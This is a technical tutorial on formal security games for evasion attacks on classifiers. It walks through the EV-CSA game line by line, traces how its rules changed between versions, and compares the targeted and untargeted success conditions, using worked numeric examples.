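# Security games for evasion attacks on classifiers: the chosen-sample model and its targeted and untargeted forms

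## Adversarial samples and security games: what the reader needs first

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned numeral. An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained classifier give a wrong label by altering its input, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the research to work on spam filters in 2004 and a theoretical paper of 1988. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs against neural networks.

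A security game is a procedure from cryptography that specifies what an attacker receives, what it may ask and what counts as winning. Calling a system secure then becomes a statement about how often an attacker can win. In *Mix'n'Squeeze*, Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2018) applied security games to evasion with a game called "evasion under chosen-sample attacks" (EV-CSA).

### Classifiers, accuracy and adversarial samples

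Sharad and colleagues start from a function f that gives every input its correct label, the ground truth. Nobody can write f down for photographs or emails. What people have is a pile of examples with correct labels, and training is the process of deriving from them a classifier C that imitates f. The accuracy of C is the probability that it agrees with f on an input x that comes at random from the natural distribution of inputs:

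acc(C) = Pr[C(x) = f(x)]

Nobody knows the natural distribution either, so in practice one estimates accuracy by counting correct labels on a test set. A classifier that labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly has an empirical accuracy of 95%. A randomized classifier draws fresh random values at each call and may label the same image differently each time, so one also averages its accuracy over those values.

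High accuracy is weak evidence of security, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Suppose an image has four grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255, and the attacker can shift every pixel by at most 2 levels. Away from the ends of the scale, each pixel has 5 possible values, so the attacker can choose from 5⁴ = 625 images, including the original. The classifier may label 624 of them correctly and still lose to an attacker who finds the last one. If every natural image has one such misclassified neighbour, and those neighbours never occur naturally, accuracy is 100% and the attacker succeeds every time. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the attacker can choose from 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, images.

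Evasion leaves training alone. NIST separates it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself before anyone puts the classifier to use. In an evasion attack the attacker begins with a natural input x, the starting sample, whose correct label is y, and submits an altered version x′, the adversarial sample. In the definition of Sharad and colleagues x′ has to meet these conditions together:

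- d(x, x′) ≤ ε: the distance between the two inputs stays within a distortion budget ε.
- f(x′) = y: the correct label has not changed.
- C(x′) ≠ y: the classifier gets it wrong.

Without the middle condition, an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8 and claim success when the classifier correctly answers "8". Checking the condition would require a person to look at every altered image, so experimenters usually keep the attacker's budget small instead, reasoning that an image so close to the original must still show the same thing.

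### Measuring the change

Everything then hangs on how one measures distance. Work on images mostly uses three measures. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares, take the root. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change at any single pixel. Let the starting sample be the four-pixel image (100, 150, 200, 50), and compare two ways of altering it:

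| Altered image | Change at each pixel | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (103, 150, 196, 50) | 3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 |
| (102, 152, 202, 52) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 | 2 |

The first image is closer to the original under L0, and the second is closer under L2 and L∞. With a budget of ε = 3, only the first image is within the budget under L0, only the second under L∞, and neither under L2. A budget therefore needs a named distance and a brightness scale. Many authors rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which turns a change of 4 levels out of 255 into roughly 0.016.

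None of these measures suits every application. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) treats the choice as specific to the task. For spam, the budget might be the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its point. For malicious PDF files, the attacker can only add content, because removing it is not feasible. Real attackers may not think in budgets. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Cropping can change nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a small L∞ budget would exclude attacks that people carry out in practice.

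### Results that nobody could compare

Biggio and colleagues also wrote that researchers have to state their assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change the data. These assumptions are usually called a threat model. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that most publications on these attacks neglected the threat model. Those that did state one used inconsistent terms. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), earlier work had used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different threat models, often giving one term several meanings. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that this inconsistency also led to unstated assumptions about the attacker's limits, some of them unrealistic. One of its examples is defensive distillation, which modifies a neural network's weights to make attacks harder.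 The defence did limit the attacker in some respects, but a different attack strategy could get around it.

Attack success rates alone don't show which of two classifiers is stronger if the attacks were tested under different conditions. Suppose one team reports that attacks succeed 10% of the time against its classifier, and another reports 40%. If the first team allowed changes of 2 brightness levels and showed the attacker only labels, while the second allowed changes of 8 levels and gave the attacker the whole network, the second classifier may well be the stronger one.

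*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. A critic can refute a claim of robustness to any change by replacing the picture with a different one. If "robust" is left undefined, the defender can dismiss each successful attack as out of scope. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) called for clearly stated rules, with attacker goals drawn from real systems.

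NIST describes a history of defences that researchers tested against relatively weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke. Its examples include ten methods for detecting adversarial samples in one study and thirteen defences in another. Vague assumptions probably explain only part of this, since a researcher can state the rules precisely and still test with a weak attack. But when the rules are stated, a reader can at least tell whether a later attack refutes the original claim or falls outside it.

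### The signature game

Cryptographers had faced a similar problem. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without saying against what kind of attack, so it was no surprise when an unforeseen attack broke them. They defined the kind of attack and what counts as a break separately, then proved a scheme secure for the most demanding combination of the two.

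A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a public key, which everyone may see, and a matching secret key. The signing algorithm uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message. Verification uses the public key to check whether a signature is valid for a given message. Written as a game, the definition goes like this:

1. Key generation runs, and the attacker receives the public key.
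2. The attacker may send any message to a signing oracle, which returns a valid signature. An oracle is a procedure that the attacker can call for its answer without seeing how it computes that answer. The attacker may call it again and again, choosing each message in the light of the earlier replies.
3. The attacker outputs one message and one signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature is valid for that message and the attacker never sent that message to the oracle.

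Goldwasser and colleagues justify giving the attacker such a generous signing oracle with the example of a notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. The winning condition is also generous, since the attacker can win by forging a signature on any new message, even a nonsensical one. A scheme that prevents this also prevents more ambitious forgeries.

The last clause of step 4 is needed to rule out a trivial win. Without it, the attacker could request a signature on some message, return that same signature, and win against every scheme. This corresponds to no real attack. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to passing around a document with someone's authentic handwritten signature, which nobody would call forgery.

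Whether Michael Rabin's signature scheme is secure depends on whether the game gives the attacker an oracle. The public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and a signature on a message is a square root of that message modulo n (the remainder after division by n). For an attacker who only sees signatures on messages that others chose, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring n. With the oracle, the attacker can request signatures on messages of its choice. Let n = 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, which leaves remainder 23, and requests a signature on 23. That number has four square roots modulo 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The signer does not know which one the attacker started from. If the reply is 45, the attacker adds 10 + 45 = 55, takes the greatest common divisor of 55 and 77, and gets 11, a secret prime. A reply of 32 gives 42 and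 the other prime, 7. The other two replies reveal nothing, so each query succeeds half the time, and a few queries break the scheme completely.

### What evasion games copy

Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting, advise treating a security game as a probability experiment, with the final line as the test for a win. Games for evasion adapt three parts of this experiment. The attacker starts with a stated amount of knowledge about the classifier instead of a public key. The oracle returns the classifier's label for an input the attacker chooses. The attacker wins if the classifier gives a wrong label to an input altered within the budget. The game still excludes trivial wins, such as submitting an unaltered photograph that the classifier was already getting wrong.

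The analogy is weak in the winning condition. Anyone with the public key can check a forged signature by running the verification algorithm. Checking an evasion requires the ground truth f for an input that may never have existed before, and no algorithm computes f, which would require a perfect classifier.

"Game" also has an older meaning, from game theory, and the literature on evasion uses both. In game theory, the attacker and the defender each try to maximise a payoff, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) give the attacker a reward for each attack, minus a penalty if the defender detects it. With a penalty of 8, an aggressive attack worth 10 brings only 2 when detected, so a mild attack worth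 3 that goes undetected is the better choice. The defender weighs detections against false alarms. They find that in equilibrium the defender must choose its classifier at random from a small set. A security game in the cryptographic sense has no payoffs or equilibrium. The defender follows a fixed procedure, and the analyst asks only how often the best possible attacker wins.

### Advantage and "every efficient attacker"

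An attacker can always win by luck, so a definition of security needs a baseline. In one of the encryption games that Keeler and Smyth explain, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. A random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the amount by which its probability of winning exceeds ½. If the scheme is secure, that probability is at most ½ plus a negligible amount. In a signature forgery game, a random guess almost never produces a valid signature, so the baseline is practically zero and the advantage is the probability of winning.

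Every scheme has a security parameter κ, in effect the length of its keys. A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in κ. For example, 2^−κ is negligible, and at κ = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The function 1/κ³, about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the same κ, is not negligible. An attacker with that chance of success per attempt can expect one success in κ³ attempts, or about two million.

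The bound must hold for every efficient attacker, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in κ. Some limit is unavoidable because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible string as a signature and run the public verification on each. Within that limit, the definition covers every method, including those nobody has invented yet, so showing that known attacks fail does not establish the bound. The limit is also far looser than the caps on effort in some tests of classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects caps such as a few thousand attack iterations, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a classifier more robust.

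Cryptographers support claims about every efficient attacker by reduction. They show that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring. NIST contrasts cryptography that is provably secure even against unlimited computing power with widely used learning algorithms that have no such proofs. This overstates the strength of most cryptography, including signatures, which is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. But NIST is surely right that most defences for classifiers are used because they appear to work in practice. An ordinary image classifier also has no security parameter κ, such as a key length, that its owner can increase until the attacker's chance of success is negligible, so whoever writes an evasion game has to choose the success rate that counts as a breach.

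## The chosen-sample game, line by line

The name "evasion under chosen-sample attacks" echoes the chosen-message attack on signatures. The attacker chooses which inputs to ask the classifier about, and also which altered inputs to submit for scoring. Sharad and colleagues published several versions of the game between December 2018 and March 2020, and the rules changed along the way. In condensed form, with X for the set of natural samples and t for the target label, the 2020 version runs like this:

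```
Game EV-CSA
 1  q ← 0;  n ← 0;  used ← empty list
 2  run the attacker on (ε, N, code of C, X),
    with access to Classify and Attack
 3  output n / N

Oracle Classify(x)
 4  y ← C(x), with fresh random values
 5  return y

Oracle Attack(x, x′, t)
 6  if q = N, or x is in used, or d(x, x′) > ε: stop here
 7  q ← q + 1;  add x to used
 8  y ← C(x′), with fresh random values
 9  if y meets the success condition: n ← n + 1
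10  return nothing
```

The arrow assigns the value on its right to the name on its left. In a targeted attack, the success condition in line 9 is y = t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, but the condition must be worded carefully so that an adversary can't meet it without attacking anything.

### What each line is for

Line 1 initializes three variables. q is the number of samples scored so far, n is the number of successes among them, and "used" lists the starting samples on which the attacker has already made its attempt.

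Line 2 gives the attacker its inputs. The bound ε limits how far it may move an image, and N is the number of images it must submit. The classifier's code represents what the attacker knows, so how much of the code it gets depends on the kind of attacker being modeled. Even an attacker with all the code does not know the random values that a randomized classifier will draw at its next call. The attacker uses the natural samples in X as starting points. Line 2 does not prescribe an attack method, so the output is always a score for one attacker against one classifier.

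Line 3 divides by N, the number of samples the attacker was supposed to submit, rather than by q, the number that were scored. Otherwise, with N = 4, an attacker could submit only the one sample it is sure of and get 1/1, or 100%, instead of 1/4.

N also determines how selective the attacker can be. Suppose X contains 10,000 images and the attacker can find working alterations for 100 of them. With N = 100, it submits exactly those and scores 100%, but with N = 10,000 it has to try every image and scores 1%. Since the same classifier and attacker can produce both figures, a success rate is hard to interpret without N.

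Lines 4 and 5 are the Classify oracle. The attacker can send it any input, including a natural image, an image altered far beyond the budget, or pure static. It gets back a label, which it can use to choose its next query. An attacker with the full code gains nothing from Classify, since it can run the code itself. The oracle matters for an attacker who, like an ordinary user, sees only labels.

Line 6 contains three checks. The cap q = N keeps the output at or below 1. Without it, an attacker with 12 successes and N = 4 would get an output of 3. The distance check enforces the budget, and the check on "used" allows only one attempt per starting sample. If a submission passes, line 7 records it, line 8 runs the classifier on the altered image, and line 9 updates the score without returning anything to the attacker.

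### A run with four samples

Let the images be scanned digits with brightness from 0 to 255, let the distance be L∞ with a budget of ε = 8, and set N = 4. The attack is targeted. The attacker has prepared its images and now makes six calls to Attack:

| Call | Starting sample | Largest pixel change | Target | Label | Outcome | q | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, a "3" | 6 | 8 | 8 | success | 1 | 1 |
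| 2 | A again | 7 | 8 | not run | rejected, A already used | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B, a "4" | 11 | 9 | not run | rejected, over budget | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | C, a "7" | 8 | 1 | 1 | success, exactly on budget | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | D, a "5" | 5 | 6 | 3 | failure, wrong label but not the target | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | E, a "0" | 8 | 6 | 0 | failure | 4 | 2 |

The game outputs 2/4, or 50%. Scored as an untargeted attack, call 5 would count too and the output would be 3/4.

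Suppose the classifier would also have given the images in calls 2 and 3 their target labels. Without the two checks that rejected those images, the attacker would have succeeded in all of its first four calls and scored 100%. The classifier and the images are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes only from the rules.

In the table, a rejected sample leaves q unchanged. If the game instead counted a rejection as an attempt, call 4 would have been the last, and the result here would still be 2/4. Leaving rejections uncounted gives the attacker no advantage, because it can measure distances and keep a list of used images itself, so it learns nothing from a rejection.

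### Why there is an Attack oracle at all

The signing oracle in the signature game represents something a real attacker might have, such as access to a notary who signs on demand. Classify also represents a realistic capability, since mail filters and online image services answer queries. Sharad and colleagues explicitly say that Attack represents no actual capability of the attacker. It has the form of an oracle, but the game uses it for scoring.

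A simpler design would copy the signature game by having the attacker output a list of N images at the end and counting how many are adversarial. This works for a deterministic classifier, but Sharad and colleagues object that a randomized classifier has no well-defined set of adversarial samples, because it can label the same x′ correctly for some random values and incorrectly for others.

Their own defence, in the 2020 version called Randomized Squeezing, shows how this happens. It adds a random amount between −δ and +δ to every pixel and then simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of brightness levels. Suppose a toy classifier looks at a single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, rounds it to black or white, and answers "3" for black and "8" for white. In a natural "3" this pixel is at 0.40, and the attacker raises it to 0.52. Without noise, 0.52 always rounds to white and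 the attack works every time. With δ = 0.1, the noisy pixel is equally likely to land anywhere between 0.42 and 0.62. It rounds to white only above 0.50, which covers 0.12 of the 0.20 range, so the attack works in 60% of calls. With the same noise, the unaltered pixel lands between 0.30 and 0.50 and keeps its correct label.

Whether the altered image is an adversarial sample has no yes-or-no answer here, because only the outcomes of individual classifier calls can be counted. Line 8 therefore runs the classifier again, and line 9 scores the label it returns.

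More recent defences have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Purification defences use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean an input before the classifier labels it. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different outputs of such a model for the same image, and reports that this variation can cause wrong predictions on images that the defence otherwise gets right. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when they evaluate robustness. EV-CSA counts the result of a single fresh run per sample.

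### With a deterministic classifier, the output is an error rate

If C always gives the same label to the same input, the fresh run in line 8 adds nothing. Let S be the set of N altered images that the attacker submits, and suppose that they are all different, they all pass the checks and the alterations leave the correct labels unchanged. For an untargeted attack, n is the number of images in S that C gets wrong, so

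n/N = (number of x′ in S with C(x′) ≠ f(x′)) / (number of images in S)

The attacker's score is the classifier's empirical error, one minus its empirical accuracy, on a test set that the attacker has assembled. For a targeted attack, it is the fraction of images in S to which the classifier assigns their target labels. The attacker can calculate its score before submitting anything by sending each image to Classify once. In the run above, if the classifier was deterministic, the attacker could have known that image E would fail and submitted it only because it had nothing better.

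Older results on deterministic classifiers can therefore often be restated as outputs of the game. If researchers report 30% accuracy on adversarial samples, with one sample per test image and every sample within a stated budget, their result corresponds to a run of untargeted EV-CSA with an output of 0.70. This correspondence does not hold if they started from several samples per image and kept all the successes.

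For a randomized classifier, the output varies from run to run. If four submitted samples succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the expected number of successes is 1.6 and the expected output is 1.6/4 = 0.40. A single run can't output 0.40, only 0 (with probability 4%), 0.25 (41%), 0.50 (46%) or 0.75 (9%), so someone who ran the game once might report 0.25 or 0.50 in good faith. Sharad and colleagues averaged over 200 repetitions, using 100 adversarial samples per attack. With the noise turned off, all repetitions gave the same output.

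*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) defines a later game that computes the average differently. Each run scores a single sample and returns 1 or 0, and the success rate is the expected value over runs. The two games measure much the same thing, but they use "Classify" differently. In *SoK*, "Classify" is the defender's last step, which applies any defence in place at the time of use and produces the label for scoring. The attacker gets labels through a separate oracle. In EV-CSA, the attacker uses "Classify", and scoring happens in "Attack".

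### One attempt per starting sample

Sharad and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that changing a few pixels of a successful adversarial sample very likely produces another successful one, and that the attacker should get credit for only one of them.

Suppose X has ten images and the classifier is vulnerable on only one of them. With N = 10 and no rule against repeats, the attacker finds a working alteration of that image, makes nine near-copies and scores 10/10. With the rule, the attacker has to attack all ten images and scores 1/10, which fairly reflects how widespread the weakness is.

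Randomized classifiers provide another reason for the rule. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a randomized classifier that can decline to label an input, and points out that even a clean image will probably be rejected at some point if it is evaluated often enough. A long series of attacks on one image would therefore lower the measured accuracy by chance alone. The paper addresses this by fixing a set of noise values for the whole series. EV-CSA instead keeps the noise fresh and limits the series to one scored attempt.

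The rule excludes repeated attempts, which real attackers do make. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who submits the same input until the classifier mislabels it. They call the effect the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability p at each call, it gets k calls in a row right with probability p^k. For p = 0.95, the attacker succeeds with probability 5% on one attempt and about 64% over 20 attempts, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. A deterministic classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so repetition doesn't help the attacker.

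Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an input and returns the label chosen by majority vote. They built a deterministic version that uses the same noise every time. For each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they computed labels for 100,000 noisy copies and grouped these into votes of various sizes. The attacker only resubmitted the image, without optimising anything. As the number of attempts grew, the randomized version did worse than the deterministic one, even with votes of 100 copies, the number that the original defence used.

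Lucas and colleagues note that the two versions have the same expected accuracy on a single attempt. EV-CSA scores only a single attempt, so it would not distinguish them on this test, although one is plainly worse against a persistent attacker. Whether that matters depends on where the classifier will be used. The game is a close match for a gate that calls a guard after one failed face scan, but not for a spam filter that lets an attacker submit the same message a thousand times.

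A persistent attacker in EV-CSA can send one image to Classify a thousand times and see the wrong label on some of those calls. In a deployed spam filter, each of those errors would be a delivered message. The attacker can learn from them, but the game scores only calls to Attack.

### How the rules changed between 2018 and 2020

The version of December 2018 already had the two oracles, but Attack was much more permissive:

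| | December 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker submits | x′ | x, x′ and a target label |
| A sample succeeds if | its label differs from the ground truth | its label meets the targeted or untargeted condition |
| Distance check | none | d(x, x′) ≤ ε |
| Repeats | no exact repeat of x′ | one attempt per starting sample |
| Attack returns | the label | nothing |

The May 2019 version added the starting sample, the target, the budget and the one-attempt rule. The budget and the one-attempt rule both require the starting sample. An Attack oracle that receives only x′ can't measure its distance from the starting sample or check whether that sample has already been used.

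Without a budget, the attacker did not have to make subtle changes, or any changes at all. A classifier that is right on 95% of 10,000 test images is wrong on 500 of them. Under the 2018 rules, an attacker with N = 100 could find 100 of those 500 images, submit them unaltered, and score 100%. It could also submit entirely new images that no one would confuse with the originals. The budget rules out these new images by limiting how far each submission can be from its starting sample. An unaltered image is at distance 0, which is within any budget, so the success condition has to exclude images the classifier already gets wrong.

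The ban on exact repeats barely limited the attacker, because changing one pixel by one brightness level makes a formally new image. The attacker could therefore still submit the near-copies described above. Moving the ban from x′ to x fixed this, because the starting sample stays the same however many variations the attacker makes of it.

The target label lets the game score an attack by whether it produces a specific class. The experiments by Sharad and colleagues included attacks whose target is the class after the correct one, so a "9" should become a "0". An attack that turns the "9" into a "4" instead has failed, but it would count as a success in the 2018 game. The attacker passes a target along with each sample, so the target can vary between images, as this kind of attack requires.

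A further, modest advantage is that the scorer can compare a label with t without knowing the ground truth of x′. The scorer relies on a small ε to keep the correct label unchanged.

Finally, the 2018 version of Attack returned the label, which made it a second Classify oracle with its own allowance of queries. This made little difference to an attacker who could already query Classify without limit. But an attacker who was supposed to have no access to labels, and had to prepare its samples on a substitute classifier, could get up to N labels from Attack. Once Attack returns nothing, one can restrict label queries without changing how samples are scored.

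### What the pseudocode leaves open

The 2020 rules don't require x to come from X. Line 2 gives the attacker the natural samples, but nothing in Attack stops it from inventing starting samples to get around the one-attempt rule. Take an adversarial image with four grey pixels, (103, 150, 196, 50), and a budget of 2 under L∞. As in the earlier four-pixel example, 625 images are within the budget, and the attacker can name any of them as the starting sample. Once it has found this one misclassified image, it can submit the image, or near-copies of it, with a new invented starting sample each time. With N = 100, it can score 100/100 from a single discovery. Sharad and colleagues surely did not intend this, and experiments that draw their starting samples from a fixed test set avoid the problem, but a proof about the game would have to deal with the rules as written. Adding the condition "stop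 if x is not in X" to line 6 would fix this.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game avoids the problem by not letting the attacker choose the starting sample. When the attack has to begin from a natural image, an oracle supplies the image and its correct label. The attacker therefore can't pick the weakest images, so its success rate measures how vulnerable the images it receives are, rather than those it would choose in EV-CSA.

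A more general option is to judge the whole run. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a game for AI systems with a test that checks the complete record of the run to decide whether the attack was trivial. In its example, an attacker who can alter the training data teaches a model that elephants can fly, then asks it whether they can. EV-CSA checks one submission at a time and keeps only a list of used starting samples. A test over the full record could compare submissions with one another and, for instance, refuse credit for two nearly identical adversarial samples, whatever starting samples the attacker claims for them.

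The number of calls to Classify has no limit either. For a deterministic classifier on four-pixel images with a budget of 2, an attacker can try all 625 candidates around each starting sample and never miss a vulnerable starting sample. Realistic images have far too many candidates to try, but the attacker can still make as many queries as its resources allow, and the output doesn't show how many it made. One attacker might need 500 calls per image and another 5 million, but if both end with n/N = 0.8, they get the same score. A company that charges for queries, or blocks users who send too many, would see a large difference between them. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework, the oracles that answer queries about the model count how many queries the attacker has left. EV-CSA could do the same with a third counter and a check before line 4.

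Attack doesn't return whether a sample succeeded, which leaves another gap in the model. A spammer can send a batch to mailboxes it controls, see which messages arrive, and build the next batch on what worked. EV-CSA can represent this learning only as calls to Classify. Without that access, an attacker in the 2020 game must commit to all N samples without learning how the earlier ones fared. The game is therefore a reasonable model of a single large mailing, but it underestimates attackers who can send a second one.

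## Choosing the success condition: targeted, untargeted and the trivial wins to exclude

The rules so far settle the success condition only for a targeted attack, where it is C(x′) = t. For an untargeted attack, "wrong" needs something to compare the classifier's answer with, and researchers have picked three different things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort earlier definitions by this choice:

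- Prediction change, C(x′) ≠ C(x): the label for the altered input differs from the classifier's own label for the original.
- Error region, C(x′) ≠ f(x′): the label is wrong for the altered input.
- Corrupted instance, C(x′) ≠ f(x): the label is wrong for the original input. Here x′ counts as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier's job is to recover the label of x.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) calls the error-region test "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance test "constant in the ball", where the ball is the set of all inputs within the budget. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes the two as contradictory in some respects. The untargeted form of EV-CSA uses prediction change, as do Norton and Qi (2017) in *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, a tool for visualising attacks on a digit classifier. In their formal definition, which has no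 budget, the attacker seeks the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

### One classifier, five submissions

Suppose each input is a grey patch with a brightness from 0 to 100. The correct label is "dark" below 50 and "light" from 50 up, but the classifier puts the boundary at 60 instead. The attacker may change the brightness by up to 12.

| Brightness | f(x) | C(x) | f(x′) | C(x′) | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
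|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 → 58 | light | light | light | dark | success | success | success |
| 55, unaltered | light | dark | light | dark | – | success | success |
| 55 → 62 | light | dark | light | light | success | – | – |
| 45 → 52 | dark | dark | light | dark | – | success | – |
| 49 → 61 | dark | dark | light | light | success | – | success |

Only the move from 65 to 58 counts under all three tests. It is ordinary evasion, in which the patch is still light but the classifier no longer labels it light.

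The classifier already misclassifies the patch at 55, so submitting it unaltered counts as a success under both the error-region and corrupted-instance tests. The prediction-change test excludes this case, but it counts moving the same patch to 62, where the classifier is right, as a success. The attacker can then win by correcting the classifier's mistake.

Moving a patch from 45 to 52 turns it from dark to light, but the classifier still labels it dark. Only the error-region test counts this as a successful attack. Moving a patch from 49 to 61 also changes the correct label, and the classifier's prediction changes to match, yet two of the tests still count the attack as successful. They would do so even against a flawless classifier. If the learnt boundary were exactly 50, a move from 49 to 51 would still change the prediction, while no submission could meet the error-region test. Diochnos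 and colleagues make the same point in general terms and cite a proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict under the corrupted-instance test.

A targeted test with "dark" as the target would count the moves from 65 to 58 and from 45 to 52 as successes, along with the unaltered patch at 55. The patch that started at 45 was already dark, so the attacker's target in that case was the original's correct label.

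### When the tests agree

If the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, then f(x′) = f(x), so the error-region and corrupted-instance tests compare C(x′) with the same label. If the classifier also labels the starting sample correctly, then C(x) = f(x), and the prediction-change test agrees with both. Diochnos and colleagues consider these two assumptions valid in some natural settings, such as when the original and altered images look alike to people and the classifier labels the original correctly. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also say that the definitions coincide under natural conditions for problems like image classification, in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018).

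Outside those conditions the gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are strings of random bits, labelled "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct rule looks at 4 bits, while the learnt rule requires those 4 and 96 others. To get a "yes" from the classifier, an attacker has to change every 0 among those 100 bits to 1, which takes about 50 changes on average, so the classifier looks very robust by the prediction-change test. But the attacker can reach an input that the classifier gets wrong by setting just the 4 bits in the correct rule to 1, which takes 2 changes on average. The correct answer is then "yes", and the classifier almost certainly still answers "no". The corrupted-instance figure is about 47, because one string in 16 is a "yes" that the classifier already gets wrong and needs no changes, while the rest need about 50 (50 × 15/16 ≈ 47).

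The difference also affects what a theorem establishes. Fawzi and colleagues showed that small changes can make a classifier change its prediction on certain distributions of inputs. Diochnos and colleagues later pointed out that this doesn't guarantee the new prediction is wrong, so they recommended the error-region test as the default definition.

The error-region test needs f(x′), which the scorer usually doesn't know. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* also prefers that test, but concedes that the corrupted-instance test has an obvious advantage because it needs only the correct label of x, which every labelled test set supplies. Perhaps this is why, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), researchers have studied the error-region version much less. Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition from its approximation, which seems right.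 One can define success as C(x′) ≠ f(x′) but score C(x′) ≠ f(x), relying on a small budget to keep the two conditions equivalent. EV-CSA could easily do this because it starts from labelled test samples.

### Scoring without attacking

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018; the 2020 edition contains the rules given earlier) first defines success in words. A targeted sample succeeds if the classifier gives it a chosen label different from the true one, and an untargeted sample succeeds if it gets any label other than the true one. The introduction adds that adversarial samples come from correctly classified ones. The pseudocode omits the conditions about true labels and correct classification, and tests only whether C(x′) = t for a targeted sample or C(x′) ≠ C(x) for an untargeted one. The error rate defined for the experiments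 does compare the classifier's labels with the ground truth, but anyone who implements the game from the pseudocode, or proves something about it, will use different rules from the ones stated in words.

In the targeted form, an attacker can beat any deterministic classifier without altering an image. The attacker picks any natural image x, queries Classify for its label, and submits (x, x, C(x)). The submission succeeds because the distance is 0 and the classifier returns the same label again. With N = 100, the attacker scores 100% with 100 queries. Norton and Qi's definition has the same gap. Under it, the attacker looks for the nearest image that gets the target label, which is the original image if it already has that label.

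Requiring t ≠ y, where y is the correct label of x, prevents wins with unaltered images only when the classifier labels those images correctly. If the classifier labels a "4" as "9", the attacker can submit the image unaltered with the target "9", which satisfies t ≠ y. An attacker can therefore still fill its N submissions with unaltered images that the classifier already mislabels, as under the 2018 rules.

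The untargeted form C(x′) ≠ C(x) does not count unaltered images as wins if the classifier is deterministic. The attacker can still win by collecting images that the classifier gets wrong and altering them slightly until the label changes, perhaps often to the correct one, as with the patch that went from 55 to 62.

If the classifier is randomized, an attacker can succeed without altering the image. The test runs the classifier on x and on x′, with fresh random values each time, and the attacker succeeds if the two labels differ. Suppose the classifier labels some image correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise always gives the same wrong label, and the attacker submits x′ = x. The labels differ if only the one for x′ is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or if only the one for x is wrong, also with probability 0.09, for a total of 0.18. An attacker who submits 100 such images unaltered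 can expect 18 successes, including 9 in which the classifier labels the submitted image correctly.

### Repaired tests

Both forms can use the same repair. Let y be the recorded correct label of x.

```
Before the run
    X₀ ← the samples in X that C labels correctly

Targeted test, for a submission (x, x′, t)
    x is in X₀,  t ≠ y,  and C(x′) = t

Untargeted test, for a submission (x, x′)
    x is in X₀,  and C(x′) ≠ y
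```

The budget and the limit of one attempt per starting sample do not change, and N can be at most the size of X₀. Requiring x to be in X₀ also prevents the adversary from using invented starting samples. Against a deterministic classifier, an unaltered image now scores nothing in either the targeted or the untargeted form, because C(x) = y for every x in X₀.

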